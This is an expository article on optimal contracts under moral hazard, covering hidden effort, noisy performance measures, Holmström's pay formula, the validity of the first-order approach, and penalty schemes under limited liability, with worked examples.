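# Optimal contracts when effort is hidden and results are measured with noise

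## What the principal can and cannot observe

In a principal-agent relationship, the principal pays the agent to act on her behalf. A common convention is to call the principal "she" and the agent "he". Examples include employers and workers, clients and lawyers, patients and doctors, and shareholders and managers.

The work is a burden to the agent, and the principal gets the benefit. If she could see what he did, she could pay him for doing it, but often she cannot. A shareholder does not watch the chief executive make decisions, and a patient lacks the training to judge whether the doctor took enough care. Economists call the problem moral hazard, or hidden action, when the agent's action affects the principal and she cannot observe it or write it into the contract. "Moral hazard" is the older term and comes from insurance. Arrow (1984) pointed out in *The Economics of Agency* that fire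 insurance makes the owner less careful and even gives him a reason to commit arson.

When the principal cannot observe effort, pay has to depend on results, which are partly due to luck. A harvest, for example, depends on the tenant's diligence and the weather. How well any payment rule can work depends on what the results reveal about the agent's effort, how accurately anyone can measure them, who sees the measurement, and how well the principal understands the work.

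### The order of events

The standard model has a fixed sequence.

1. The principal commits to a contract, a rule that gives a payment for each value of a signal. The signal, or performance measure, is whatever she will be able to observe and pay on.
2. The agent accepts and chooses an action, which she does not see.
3. The action and chance together produce the outcome, the result she cares about.
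4. The signal appears.
5. She pays what the contract prescribes for that signal and keeps the rest of the outcome's value.

*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) has the same timing but no separate step for the signal, because in the simplest version of the model the outcome is the signal. The commitment in step 1 matters because the agent has already done the work by step 5, and a principal free to change her mind would then pay nothing. An agent who foresaw this would not work.

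### Costs, chances and payoffs

Suppose the agent can choose among n actions and the work can end in m outcomes. Action i costs him cᵢ. Outcome j is worth rⱼ to the principal, and it occurs with probability qᵢⱼ when he takes action i. Her expected reward from action i is the average

Rᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ rⱼ.

If pay depends on the outcome, a contract is a list of payments t₁, …, tₘ, and an agent who takes action i can expect to receive

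Tᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ.

When both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average amounts, the agent's payoff is Tᵢ − cᵢ and the principal's is Rᵢ − Tᵢ. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) uses essentially the same notation.

The two payoffs add up to Rᵢ − cᵢ, the welfare of action i. The payment cancels out, so a contract can change the total only by changing what the agent does. This is no longer true if the agent dislikes risk. He then values a payment t at u(t), where u rises more and more slowly, so variable pay is worth less to him than a steady wage with the same average. The principal doesn't gain what the agent loses, because the average payment is the same.

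Since the principal cannot order an action, she has to make it attractive. A contract is incentive compatible for action i if

Tᵢ − cᵢ ≥ Tₖ − cₖ for every other action k.

When two actions leave the agent equally well off, the usual convention is that he takes the one the principal prefers, because a tiny bonus would be enough to make him choose it.

The agent must also be willing to sign the contract. The participation constraint therefore requires that his payoff be at least his reservation utility, which is what he could get elsewhere. Holmström (2016) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that the principal ultimately bears the burden of any extra risk or effort she imposes on the agent, because she has to compensate him for it. Whatever the agent earns above his cost and his outside option is his rent.

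Many versions of the model add limited liability, a lower bound on payments. The bound is usually tⱼ ≥ 0, so the principal can never charge the agent. If the agent is risk-neutral and payments have no lower bound, the principal can simply sell him the project for slightly less than the most welfare he can generate, and he then works for himself. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, set this solution aside as unrealistic, since a salesperson does not typically buy the company from its owner.

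The standard model also assumes that, at signing, the principal and the agent both know the costs, the probabilities, the rewards and each other's preferences. The principal can therefore work out which action the agent will choose under any contract, even though she will not see him choose it. She is never in doubt about what he did, but she cannot make his pay depend on it.

That shared knowledge also distinguishes hidden action from hidden type, or adverse selection, where the agent knows something relevant before he signs that the principal doesn't. For example, a buyer of life insurance may know better than the insurer how likely he is to die young.

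### A small example

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen illustrate the model with three actions and three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. We can think of action 1 as idling, action 2 as ordinary effort and action 3 as hard work.

| | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Cost | Expected reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
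| Action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The expected reward is ½·1 + ½·7 = 4 for ordinary effort (action 2) and ⅙·1 + ⅚·7 = 6 for hard work (action 3). Hard work costs the agent 1 more than ordinary effort and raises the expected reward by 2, so it is worth having. The agent's outside option is worth zero, and he never loses by signing because he can idle at no cost and payments cannot be negative.

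Now suppose the principal offers to pay 0, 1 or 3 according to the outcome. The agent's expected pay is 0 from idling, 2 from ordinary effort and 8/3 from hard work. After subtracting his costs he is left with 0, 1 and 2/3, so he chooses ordinary effort. The principal gets 4 − 2 = 2 and the agent keeps a rent of 1, for a total of 3 when they could have had 4. The contract rewards hard work too weakly, because moving from ordinary effort to hard work raises the agent's expected pay by 2/3 but his cost by 1.

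### If she could see the action

If the principal could observe the action and make pay depend on it, she could offer 2 for action 3 (hard work) and nothing for anything else. The agent would then get 0 from working hard, 0 from idling and −1 from ordinary effort. He would work hard, and paying him 2.01 would make him strictly prefer it to idling. At a wage of 2, her profit would be 6 − 2 = 4. She could not do better, because no action creates a surplus of more than 4 and he will not accept less than 0. A similar contract for action 2 (ordinary effort) would earn her only 3.

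Economists call this a forcing contract. It achieves the first-best, which is the best outcome the principal can get when the contract can depend on the agent's action. If it can't depend on the action, the best outcome she can get is called the second-best.

The forcing contract also protects a risk-averse agent from risk. It pays him a fixed wage for the agreed action whatever the outcome, so a risk-neutral principal carries all the risk. Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, considered fees that depend directly on the act but did not pursue them, remarking that the theory loses much of its interest because such a fee can force any act the principal likes.

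*Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, lists several ways an action can fall outside a contract. The principal may not see the action, may see it but have been unable to describe it properly in advance, or may be unable to prove to a court which action the agent took. The effect on the contract is the same in each case, so an employee's dawdling counts as a hidden action in the theory even when the manager sees it but cannot prove it.

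The principal does not always lose by being unable to observe the agent's effort. Arrow noted that if chance played no part, the principal could infer the action from the outcome. Holmström adds the case of a risk-neutral agent who can take over the whole project, and a less obvious case in which some outcomes are impossible unless the agent slacks. For example, if output equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1, and the agreed effort is 5, an output of 4.8 proves that the agent broke the agreement. The principal can therefore pay a flat wage for any output of 5 or more and threaten a severe penalty for anything less, and an agent who keeps the agreement will never be penalized.

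In the running example, an outcome of 0 occurs only under action 1, so a principal who sees a 0 knows that the agent idled. Ordinary effort and hard work are harder to tell apart, because both can produce a 1 or a 7. A 1 is three times as likely after ordinary effort as after hard work, so it is some evidence of ordinary effort. But hard work also produces a 1 one time in six, so any contract that pays less for a 1 sometimes penalises an agent who worked hard.

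### Where observation fails

In the textbook model, only step 2, the agent's action, is hidden. Everyone, including a court, can observe the outcome, so the principal in the example knows whether she received 0, 1 or 7 and can pay the agent accordingly.

In this model, the outcome is both the principal's income and her evidence about the agent's action. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) attributes the shape of the best contract to the second role. Pay varies with the outcome because the outcome is a signal about an action nobody observed directly. In the theory, the agent earns more after a 7 because a 7 is more likely when he has worked hard, not because a 7 is worth more. The two explanations are hard to distinguish because the same number is both income and evidence.

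When results are measured with noise, the principal's income can differ from the evidence used to set pay. Suppose a bookkeeper sometimes records a 7 as a 1. The principal still receives 7, but if pay must follow the books, the evidence is worse even though her income is unchanged. The general model in Hart and Holmström's *The theory of contracts* allows for this difference. It uses one symbol for the money the principal receives and another for the verifiable result on which pay can depend, which may or may not include that money.

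In practice, principals often have to rely on imperfect measures. A salesperson's conduct affects the firm's reputation, but the value of that reputation emerges over years. Meanwhile, the firm has only customer feedback, which unhappy customers are more likely to send. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) examines a recent variant, in which the results of noisy experiments determine whether a product launches. An agent whose bonus depends on the launch is paid partly for experimental error.

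An accurate signal can also reach only one of the parties. A worker cannot check his supervisor's impression of him, so if his bonus depends on that impression, the firm saves money by reporting a bad one. Holmström observed that labour contracts inside firms rarely mention such information even though firms use it, and he attributed firms' restraint in using it to concern for their reputation in the labour market. In other cases, the agent sees more than the principal. A driver knows about the dent in his door, but the insurer learns of it only if he files a claim. An agent may also discover, after signing but before choosing his action, that the task is easier or harder than either side had thought. Hart and Holmström count this last case as moral hazard too, because the parties knew the same things when they signed.

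So far we have assumed that the principal knows the table of probabilities, but she may not. In Gabriel Carroll's 2015 model, she knows some of the agent's possible actions but must allow for others she has never thought of. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen instead assume she knows the cost and average reward of every action, but not the probabilities behind the averages. In the running example, she would know that hard work costs 2 and brings in 6 on average, but not that the reward is 7 five times in six. For most contracts, she could not then calculate what the agent expects to earn from each action, so she could not predict which one he would take. Unlike noise in the signal, this problem would remain even if she observed the outcome perfectly.

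### Where the model comes from

Ross formulated the problem in economic terms in 1973, building on work on risk-sharing and insurance by Robert Wilson, Michael Spence and Richard Zeckhauser. These early papers mostly dealt with special cases in which the first-best is attainable. James Mirrlees studied the general problem in the mid-1970s and changed how economists write it down. He treated the agent as choosing a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a row of the table above, instead of tracking the action and the random event separately. Holmström used this formulation in 1979 to ask when information beyond the outcome itself can improve a contract.

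Mirrlees also showed that the usual way of solving the problem, which replaces the agent's full choice of effort with the condition that small changes in effort do not benefit him, is not valid in general. *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) avoids this method by finding the best contract for implementing each action and then comparing the actions.

In the models of Mirrlees and Holmström, a hidden action is costly because the agent dislikes risk. The running example instead has a risk-neutral agent whose pay cannot fall below a minimum, a version that goes back to a 1983 paper by David Sappington.

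## How pay should respond to results when the agent dislikes risk

A risk-averse agent would prefer a steady wage, but it gives him no reason to work. In 1979, Holmström derived a formula for how much pay should vary and with which outcomes.

In this version of the model, effort is a number a that the agent can raise or lower by small amounts. The outcome is an amount of money x, which everyone observes exactly. The function f(x, a) is the probability density of x when effort is a, and more effort raises the chance of exceeding any given level of x. The principal pays the agent t(x). The agent values this payment at u(t(x)), and effort lowers his utility by c(a). The principal values what she keeps at v(x − t(x)), which is just x − t(x) if she is risk-neutral.

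### Deriving the formula

The principal chooses t(x) and a to maximise her expected utility, ∫ v(x − t(x)) f(x, a) dx. The agent has to be willing to sign, so

∫ u(t(x)) f(x, a) dx − c(a) ≥ Ū,

where Ū is his reservation utility. He also has to prefer a to every other level of effort. Holmström replaced this last condition with a weaker one, that a slight change in effort gains the agent nothing:

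∫ u(t(x)) fₐ(x, a) dx = c′(a).

Here fₐ is the rate at which the probability of x changes as effort rises. The left side is what a little more effort adds to the agent's expected utility from pay, and the right side is the added disutility of that effort. The replacement is not always valid, for reasons given below.

Now suppose the principal raises the payment for one particular outcome x by just enough to give the agent one more unit of utility when x occurs. This takes 1/u′ in money and costs her v′/u′ in utility, which she loses with probability f. In return, the agent's expected utility goes up by f, which makes him more willing to sign, and his incentive to work changes by fₐ. If λ is the value to her of a unit of the agent's expected utility and μ the value of a unit of incentive, then at the best contract the cost and the benefit are equal:

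(v′/u′) f = λf + μfₐ.

Dividing by f gives Holmström's formula:

v′(x − t(x)) / u′(t(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a)/f(x, a).

The formula applies wherever it gives a payment that the two parties can afford. Otherwise, pay stays at the limit set by the agent's or the principal's wealth.

The ratio fₐ/f, called the score, is positive for outcomes that become more likely as effort rises and negative for those that become less likely. Its average is zero because probabilities sum to one, so effort can make some outcomes more likely only by making others less likely. Holmström interprets the size of the score as the incentive benefit of changing the payment for x relative to the burden of the extra risk. The change affects the agent's incentives more when |fₐ| is large, but he bears the extra risk more often when f is large.

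### Why the agent has to bear some risk

If the principal could observe effort, she would not need the incentive condition, μ would be zero, and the formula would reduce to v′/u′ = λ. This is Borch's rule, after Karl Borch's 1962 work on how insurers share risks. Under pure risk sharing, the ratio of the two parties' marginal utilities is the same in every outcome, so they cannot both gain by moving money from one outcome to another. If the principal is risk-neutral, v′ is always 1, so u′ must also be constant and the agent gets a flat wage. If only the principal dislikes risk, she gets a fixed sum and the agent keeps the rest.

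With hidden effort, μ is positive. This is easiest to see when the principal is risk-neutral and the formula becomes 1/u′(t(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ/f. If μ were zero, pay would be flat, and if it were negative, pay would be lowest after the outcomes that effort makes more likely. Either way, the agent would gain nothing from working, but the incentive condition requires him to gain c′(a). Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, gives a compact proof along these lines and credits it to Jewitt's *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* (1988).

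Proving that μ is positive takes longer when the principal is risk-averse, because pure risk sharing would already give the agent part of the output and so some reason to work. Holmström showed that the principal would still want more effort than this produces. If μ were zero or negative, she would gain from any extra effort and could ask for it without losing anything, so the contract would not be optimal. At the same λ, the agent therefore gets more than under pure risk sharing after outcomes with a positive score, and less after outcomes with a negative one.

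### The repairman

In Holmström's example, a repairman's effort a sets the mean time before a machine breaks down. The time to breakdown, x, has an exponential distribution with density f(x, a) = (1/a)e^(−x/a), and the machine earns 1 per unit of time. The principal is risk-neutral, and the repairman's utility is 2√t − a², where t is his pay.

The score is the derivative of log f with respect to a, which is (x − a)/a². Since u′(t) = 1/√t, the formula becomes

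√t = λ + μ(x − a)/a².

The incentive condition determines μ. Its left side works out as 2μ times the variance of the score, which is 1/a², and its right side is 2a. So μ = a³, and

t(x) = (λ + a(x − a))².

It remains to choose a. Holmström measures welfare as the principal's expected profit plus λ times the agent's expected utility net of effort. If effort is observable and pay is flat at λ², this comes to a + λ² − λa², which is largest at a = 1/(2λ). If effort is hidden, the variation in pay costs a further a⁴. The best effort then satisfies 4a³ + 2λa = 1. For λ = 1/2 the results are:

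| | Effort observed | Effort hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pay | 1/4 | (1/4 + x/2)² |
| Average pay | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| Principal's expected profit | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| Agent's utility net of effort | 0 | 3/4 |
| Welfare measure | 3/4 | 9/16 |

The agent is better off when his effort is hidden because the comparison keeps the weight λ fixed and lets his utility change, and he works half as hard for pay that gives him the same expected utility. If his overall utility had to be 3/4 in both cases, a principal who could observe effort would ask for effort of about 0.76 and make a profit of about 0.32, compared with 0.19 when effort is hidden.

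A flat wage of 1/4 would give the agent as much utility as the risky contract, which costs the principal 5/16 on average. The extra 1/16 compensates the agent for bearing risk.

Pay starts at 1/16 for a machine that fails at once, reaches 1/4 at the average time of 1/2, then rises at an increasing rate. Heavy penalties for early failures would be expensive because such failures are common even when the repairman does his job. Long runs are rare and earn him a large bonus. If the machine lasts longer than about 2.9, which happens about three times in a thousand, he gets more than the machine has earned. Holmström remarked that the upward curve may be surprising but is not exceptional. With other distributions, pay can be linear, flatten out or even have two peaks. He also worked out how pay changes if the principal can tell which component failed.

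### Risk aversion in the running example

Suppose the agent in the running example has savings of 1 and values a payment t at u(t) = 2√(1 + t) − 2. A payment of 0 is worth 0 to him, and a small payment is worth about its face value. If the principal could see the action, she could pay a flat 3 for hard work and keep 3, or pay a flat 1.25 for ordinary effort and keep 2.75, so she would choose hard work.

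Now suppose the principal sees only the outcome. Hard work lowers the agent's utility by 1 more than ordinary effort does, and it shifts a probability of 1/3 from an outcome of 1 to an outcome of 7. For him to choose hard work, his utility from pay must be 3 higher after a 7 than after a 1. It must also average 2 to make up for his effort. His utility from pay is therefore −1/2 after a 1 and 5/2 after a 7. In money, she charges him 0.44 after a 1 and pays him 4.06 after a 7. The charge is possible because payments have no floor here. He gets nothing after a 0.

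When there are only a few actions, 1 minus the ratio of the outcome's probability under the tempting alternative to its probability under the intended action replaces the score in Holmström's formula. In the example, this term is −2 for an outcome of 1 and 0.4 for an outcome of 7, and the payments fit the formula with λ = 2 and μ = 5/8.

The average payment is now 3.31, which leaves the principal 2.69. She can still get ordinary effort for a flat 1.25 and keep 2.75. Idling always produces a 0, so she can deter it by paying nothing after a 0 and 1.25 after a 1 or a 7. She therefore settles for ordinary effort, because the risk she would have to impose to get hard work costs her 0.31, more than the 0.25 she would gain from hard work if she could see it.

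### Evidence of effort and the value of the outcome

When the principal is risk-neutral, the outcome affects pay only through its score. If the repairman's machine earned twice as much per hour and the principal still wanted the same effort from him, the best payments would not change. The value of the outcome matters when she decides how much effort to ask for. It also matters if she is risk-averse, because she then wants the agent to share her losses.

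Holmström illustrates this with accident insurance. Suppose careful driving makes accidents less likely but not less severe. The insurer then learns nothing about the driver's care from the size of a loss, so every accident has the same negative score, whether it scratches a door or wrecks the car. If the insurer is risk-neutral, the best policy covers every loss in full except for a fixed deductible. If care also reduces the size of losses, the best policy still includes a deductible, but the driver may also bear part of the remaining loss.

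In the model, the principal already knows the effort a, so when a machine breaks down early she knows it was bad luck. She pays less anyway because she committed to do so. This looks like inferring effort from results, since the score is what a statistician would use to estimate an unknown a from x. Holmström conceded that the inference reading is "not quite accurate", but thought it matched how people reason in practice.

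This makes the commitment hard to keep. Stole points out that both sides could gain by replacing the contract after the agent has done the work but before the outcome is known. The principal could offer the repairman a flat wage just above 1/4 instead of risky pay that would cost her 5/16 on average, and he would accept. But if he expected that offer, he would have no reason to work.

### When better results bring higher pay

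If the principal is risk-neutral, pay rises with the score, so it rises with output whenever the score does. The score rises with output when better outcomes are always stronger evidence of higher effort, a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio property. The repairman's score, (x − a)/a², has this property.

It is not enough that effort improves results in general. Stole gives an example with two levels of effort and three levels of output:

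| | Low output | Middling output | High output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with high effort | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability with low effort | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio term | −0.25 | −3 | 0.8 |

High effort raises both the chance that output will be at least middling and the chance that it will be high. But middling output is four times as likely after low effort as after high effort, while low output is common either way. A principal who wants high effort should therefore pay least for middling output. Suppose the agent's utility from pay is 2√t and has to average 2, and high effort reduces his utility by 0.5 more than low effort does. The best payments are then about 0.90 for low output, 0.16 for middling output and 1.35 for high output.

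Such a contract would be hard to use if the agent could destroy output, since he would turn a middling result into a low one and collect 0.90. Stole notes that pay then has to rise with output, whatever the likelihood ratios are. If many agents can also trade output among themselves, as sharecroppers might, they can cancel out any curve in the pay schedule, so pay has to be linear.

With more than two levels of effort, even the monotone likelihood ratio property may not guarantee that pay rises with output. The principal may have to deter the agent from working more than she wants as well as from working less. An outcome that is good evidence against slacking may be poor evidence against overwork, so deterring one can call for higher pay where deterring the other calls for lower pay. Grossman and Hart found a counterexample with finitely many outcomes. Ke and Ryan (2017), in *Monotonicity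 of optimal contracts without the first-order approach*, showed that the property is enough, under some technical conditions, if output can take any value in an interval.

### The first-order approach

Economists call Holmström's shortcut of checking only small changes in effort the first-order approach. Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, describes it as requiring only that the agent's utility be at a stationary point, where the curve of utility against effort is flat. The curve is flat at the agent's best choice, but it can also be flat at a lower peak or at the bottom of a dip.

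Mirrlees raised this objection in a paper that circulated in 1975 but was published only in 1999. He showed that an agent who would not make a small change in his effort might still prefer a large one. *A general solution method for moral hazard problems* (Ke and Ryan, 2018) works through a simplified version of his example. The contract is a single number z, and the agent chooses an action a between −2 and 2. His payoff is −za − (a² − 1)² and the principal's is za − 2a².

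The first-order approach gives z = 3/2 and a = 1/2 as one of two mirror-image solutions, with a payoff of 0.25 for the principal. The agent's payoff has zero slope at a = 1/2, but it is only −1.31 there, and he would do better by moving in either direction. His best reply to z = 3/2 is about −1.15, which gives him 1.62 and the principal about −4.4. The true solution is z = 0, where the agent chooses 1 or −1 and the principal gets −2.

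Mirrlees's remedy was to add a condition for each distant action that might tempt the agent. There can be very many such actions, though, and nobody had a general way to find the ones that matter. Ke and Ryan's 2018 method searches for the most tempting one. If the monotone likelihood ratio property holds, along with some technical assumptions, a single added condition is enough.

Holmström had to assume that the agent's best choice was unique, and wrote that "regrettably we have to leave the question about its validity open". The assumption holds for the repairman, because under his contract his expected payoff from effort a is 1/2 + a − a², which has a single peak at a = 1/2.

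### Conditions that make the shortcut safe

Rogerson proved that the first-order approach works if two conditions hold. One is the monotone likelihood ratio property. The other is that F(x, a), the probability that output falls short of x when effort is a, is convex in a for every x. Each further unit of effort then reduces this probability by less than the one before. If pay rises with output, the agent's expected utility also has diminishing returns to effort, so it has only one peak.

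Stole explains that the obvious proof is circular. It requires pay to rise with output, which follows from μ > 0, but the usual proof of μ > 0 assumes that the first-order approach is valid. Rogerson avoided this circularity by starting from a still weaker requirement, that a little more effort should not make the agent worse off. The multiplier on this requirement cannot be negative, so pay rises with output. He then showed that the agent's utility has zero slope in effort at the solution. Mirrlees had stated the same two conditions in 1976, but his proof had a gap.

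The convexity condition holds, for example, when output comes from either a good or a bad distribution and effort is the chance of drawing from the good one. If output is instead effort plus random noise, the condition requires larger values of the noise to be more likely than smaller ones, up to some maximum value. This rules out the normal distribution. Jewitt objected that very few of the distributions in statistics textbooks satisfy the condition. He also pointed out that the two conditions do not suffice when the principal observes more than one relevant statistic. The repairman's exponential distribution violates the convexity condition for breakdown times longer than 2a, although the first-order approach still gives the right answer for him.

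Jewitt's conditions restrict the agent's utility function as well as the distribution, and they cover more cases. Stole's examples include gamma and Poisson distributions when the agent's aversion to a given gamble does not depend on his wealth. *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems* relates Rogerson's conditions to first-order stochastic dominance, which ranks distributions by their chance of exceeding each level, and Jewitt's to second-order dominance, which also accounts for risk. But Jewitt's argument does not allow for a lower limit on pay, which puts a kink in the schedule where pay stops being zero and starts to rise. This kink can give the agent's expected utility a second peak.

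### The agent's outside option

In *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025, revised September 2026), Azevedo and Wolff show that the first-order approach is valid in a wide range of settings once the agent's reservation utility is high enough. They argue that earlier conditions were too demanding because they were meant to guarantee the approach at any reservation utility.

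In their main example, output is normally distributed around the agent's effort with a standard deviation of $50,000. The agent starts with $50,000, and his utility from money is the logarithm of his final wealth. Effort of a, measured in thousands of dollars of average output, lowers his utility by a²/30,000. The effort needed to produce $100,000 on average is therefore as unpleasant to him as losing about 28 percent of his wealth. Payments to him cannot be negative.

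The example covers a range of reservation wages. A reservation wage is the sure payment that would be worth as much to the agent as his outside option. The first-order approach fails at a reservation wage of −$1,000. The agent's outside option is then so poor that he will accept harsh terms, so the principal pays him nothing unless output is fairly high. Under this contract, the agent's expected utility has two peaks, one near the effort the principal wants and one where he makes almost no effort. The first-order approach doesn't account for the second peak.

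The approach is valid at every positive reservation wage plotted, up to $50,000. To attract an agent with better alternatives, the principal has to pay more, and she starts paying at lower levels of output. The kink moves to results so bad that they seldom happen if the agent works, and giving up stops being attractive.

Their theorem concerns the cheapest contract that induces a given level of effort. It requires the agent to be at least moderately risk-averse and the marginal cost of effort to rise. It also requires a large enough range of bad outcomes whose probabilities are convex in effort, whereas Rogerson's condition requires convexity at every level of output. With normally distributed output, this range includes everything more than one standard deviation below the average result of the lowest possible effort. When reservation utility is high enough, the kink lies inside the range,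 and the rising cost of effort outweighs anything that could create a second peak. Versions of the result cover the exponential, gamma, Poisson and binomial distributions, among others.

The theorem does not specify how high the reservation wage must be, so Azevedo and Wolff also ran numerical experiments with 25 specifications. They compared the results with the monopsony wage, which corresponds to the utility the agent would get if the principal could ignore his outside option. Except in the cases with a Student's t distribution, the first-order approach was valid at every reservation wage above a threshold, which was at most slightly above the monopsony wage.

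The t distribution, included as a deliberately hard case, looks like a normal distribution with fatter tails. Extreme results are mostly luck, so the score moves back towards zero at both ends. The monotone likelihood ratio property fails, there is no suitable range of bad outcomes, and the first-order approach often fails too.

Where the approach is valid, the contracts in the main example are simple. With logarithmic utility, 1/u′ is just the agent's wealth, so Holmström's formula sets his wealth equal to λ plus μ times the score. The score of a normal distribution is a straight line in output. In thousands of dollars, the payment is therefore

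t(x) = max(0, λ + μ(x − a)/σ² − 50),

where σ is the standard deviation. Like a stock option, the contract pays nothing up to a certain level of output and a constant share of everything above it. The exponential, gamma, Poisson, geometric and binomial distributions also have linear scores, so they lead to contracts of the same form, although in some cases the flat part disappears. Marcus Opp derived the result independently in 2025. It depends on logarithmic utility, and it does not hold where the first-order approach fails. At the reservation wage of −$1,000, the best contract is visibly curved.

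Except with the t distribution, nearly all the failures in these experiments occur at or below the monopsony wage. Below that wage, the agent's outside option has no effect on the contract. He earns more than the minimum he would accept, because the principal cannot pay him less than zero when results are bad.

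## When payments have a floor

If the principal could charge the agent as much as she liked, she could sometimes do as well as if she could see his effort. She would pay a fixed wage and threaten a heavy penalty for results that an agent who did his job would never or almost never produce. A floor on payments can rule out such threats. It also creates a separate cost, even if the agent doesn't mind risk.

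### Results that prove shirking

The simplest case is Holmström's uniform example, where output equals effort plus a random amount that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The principal gets the first-best with a flat wage and a penalty for any output below the agreed effort.

The penalty does not have to be enormous. Suppose effort a lowers the agent's utility by a²/2 and the agreed effort is 1. If he cuts his effort by d, he gains d − d²/2 in utility, and the chance that his output reveals the cut is d. A penalty that lowers his utility by 1 therefore gives him an expected loss of d, which is more than he gains.

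Economists call this a shifting support, where the support is the set of possible outcomes. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, calls the threat a "boiling-in-oil contract" and illustrates it with a Broadway producer who can embezzle 50 from his investors. The show loses 100 or earns 500, with equal chances, if he is honest, and loses 100 or earns 100 if he embezzles. Only a profit of 100 proves theft, so the investors can threaten a severe punishment for that result and pay him a flat 100 after any other. With the utility function Rasmusen chose, paying the producer 5.6 after a profit of 100 is punishment enough. He then earns far more from a flop than from a modest success, and the investors never have to charge him anything.

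The method needs outcomes that only a shirker can produce. If shirking only rules out some of the best outcomes, a diligent agent could also have produced any outcome a shirker does. In the running example, the method deters idling but not ordinary effort.

### Mirrlees's penalty scheme

When the noise in output is normally distributed, any result is possible however hard the agent works, but penalties can still bring the principal as close as she likes to the first-best. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999) gives general conditions under which this works, and normal noise is the best-known case.

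The principal pays a flat wage unless output falls below a very low cutoff, and then imposes a penalty that lowers the agent's utility by P. Stole sketches a proof.

1. The penalty has to make the last bit of effort worthwhile. So P, multiplied by the amount that a little more effort reduces the chance of a penalty, must equal the marginal cost of effort, c′(a).
2. Let the score at the cutoff be −M. Every output below the cutoff has a score at least as negative, so a little more effort reduces the chance of a penalty by at least M times that chance.
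3. The expected penalty, which is P times the chance of incurring it, is therefore at most c′(a)/M.
4. The score of a normal distribution is (x − a)/σ², so M grows without limit as the principal lowers the cutoff. The expected penalty shrinks towards zero, and so does the extra wage that makes up for it.

For example, suppose effort again costs a²/2, the principal wants effort of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The scheme then works out like this:

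| Cutoff, in standard deviations below average output | Chance of a penalty for an agent who works | Penalty needed, in utility | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 4.1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 19 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 226 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 7,500 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 165 million | 0.16 |

The contract approaches the first-best very slowly. Moving the cutoff from three standard deviations to six nearly halves the expected penalty, but requires a penalty about 700,000 times as large.

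Since a lower cutoff with a harsher penalty is always better, there is no best contract. Holmström's pay formula fails for the same reason. With a risk-neutral principal, it sets 1/u′, which is always positive, equal to λ plus μ times the score, which is negative when output is low enough. Jung, Kim and Lee (2023) call the result "Mirrlees' unpleasant theorem" in *A Proxy-Contract Based Approach to the First-Order Approach in Agency Models*.

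Holmström explains it by comparison with the uniform example. A result far out in the lower tail of the bell curve is overwhelming evidence of low effort, even though the curve seems to fade out gently. Such a result is almost as conclusive as one that only a shirker could produce.

### What the scheme depends on

The argument needs results that are arbitrarily strong evidence of shirking, which many distributions lack. The worst result for Holmström's repairman is an immediate breakdown, which has a score of −1/a. Because his marginal disutility of effort is 2a, penalties alone would reduce his expected utility by at least 2a², twice the disutility of the effort. The argument also fails for the t distribution that Azevedo and Wolff used as a hard case, because its extreme results are weak evidence.

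The agent's utility must also have no lower limit. The repairman's utility from pay, 2√t, cannot fall below zero, which limits how much the principal can threaten him. Logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so in theory the principal could make any threat she needed without taking more than the agent owned. But the penalty of 226 in the table would leave him with about one part in 10⁹⁸ of his wealth, and there is no reason to trust a utility function at that level.

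The principal also has to know the probabilities of events she has probably never seen. Suppose she believes the noise is normal and sets the cutoff at six standard deviations, but the noise follows a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. The two distributions look similar near the middle, and she could not reliably tell them apart from a few dozen past results. The chance that a diligent agent incurs the penalty is about 1 in 3,500 instead of 1 in a billion. His expected loss is about 47,000, compared with a cost of 0.5 for the effort she wants from him.

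Even if the principal has the distribution right, making the penalty rarer and harsher approaches the first-best only if the agent never slips. Suppose he has a 1 percent chance of falling ill and making no effort. If he falls ill, his expected penalty is about 5 with a cutoff of three standard deviations and about 47 with a cutoff of six. Counting both illness and bad luck, the total expected penalty is lowest, at about 0.33, with a cutoff just under four standard deviations, and rises to 0.63 at six.

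Holmström similarly criticizes the scheme as "finely tuned" to an agent who controls only the average of the distribution. He says it performs poorly if the agent learns something before choosing his effort. For instance, a salesperson who has already passed the cutoff for the month has no reason to make another sale.

The threat may also lack credibility, because the principal knows that anyone who incurs the penalty is innocent. Rasmusen's conditions favouring these contracts include credible punishment and an agent who is not very averse to risk. The same doubts apply to random inspection backed by very large fines.

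Holmström thought the scheme extremely unrealistic, but he did not think economists should simply ignore it, because effort plus normally distributed noise is such a natural case to study. The wealth limits on pay in his 1979 paper avoid the problem and are also realistic. *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) notes that limited liability laws limit penalties and that workers get a legal minimum wage however badly they perform.

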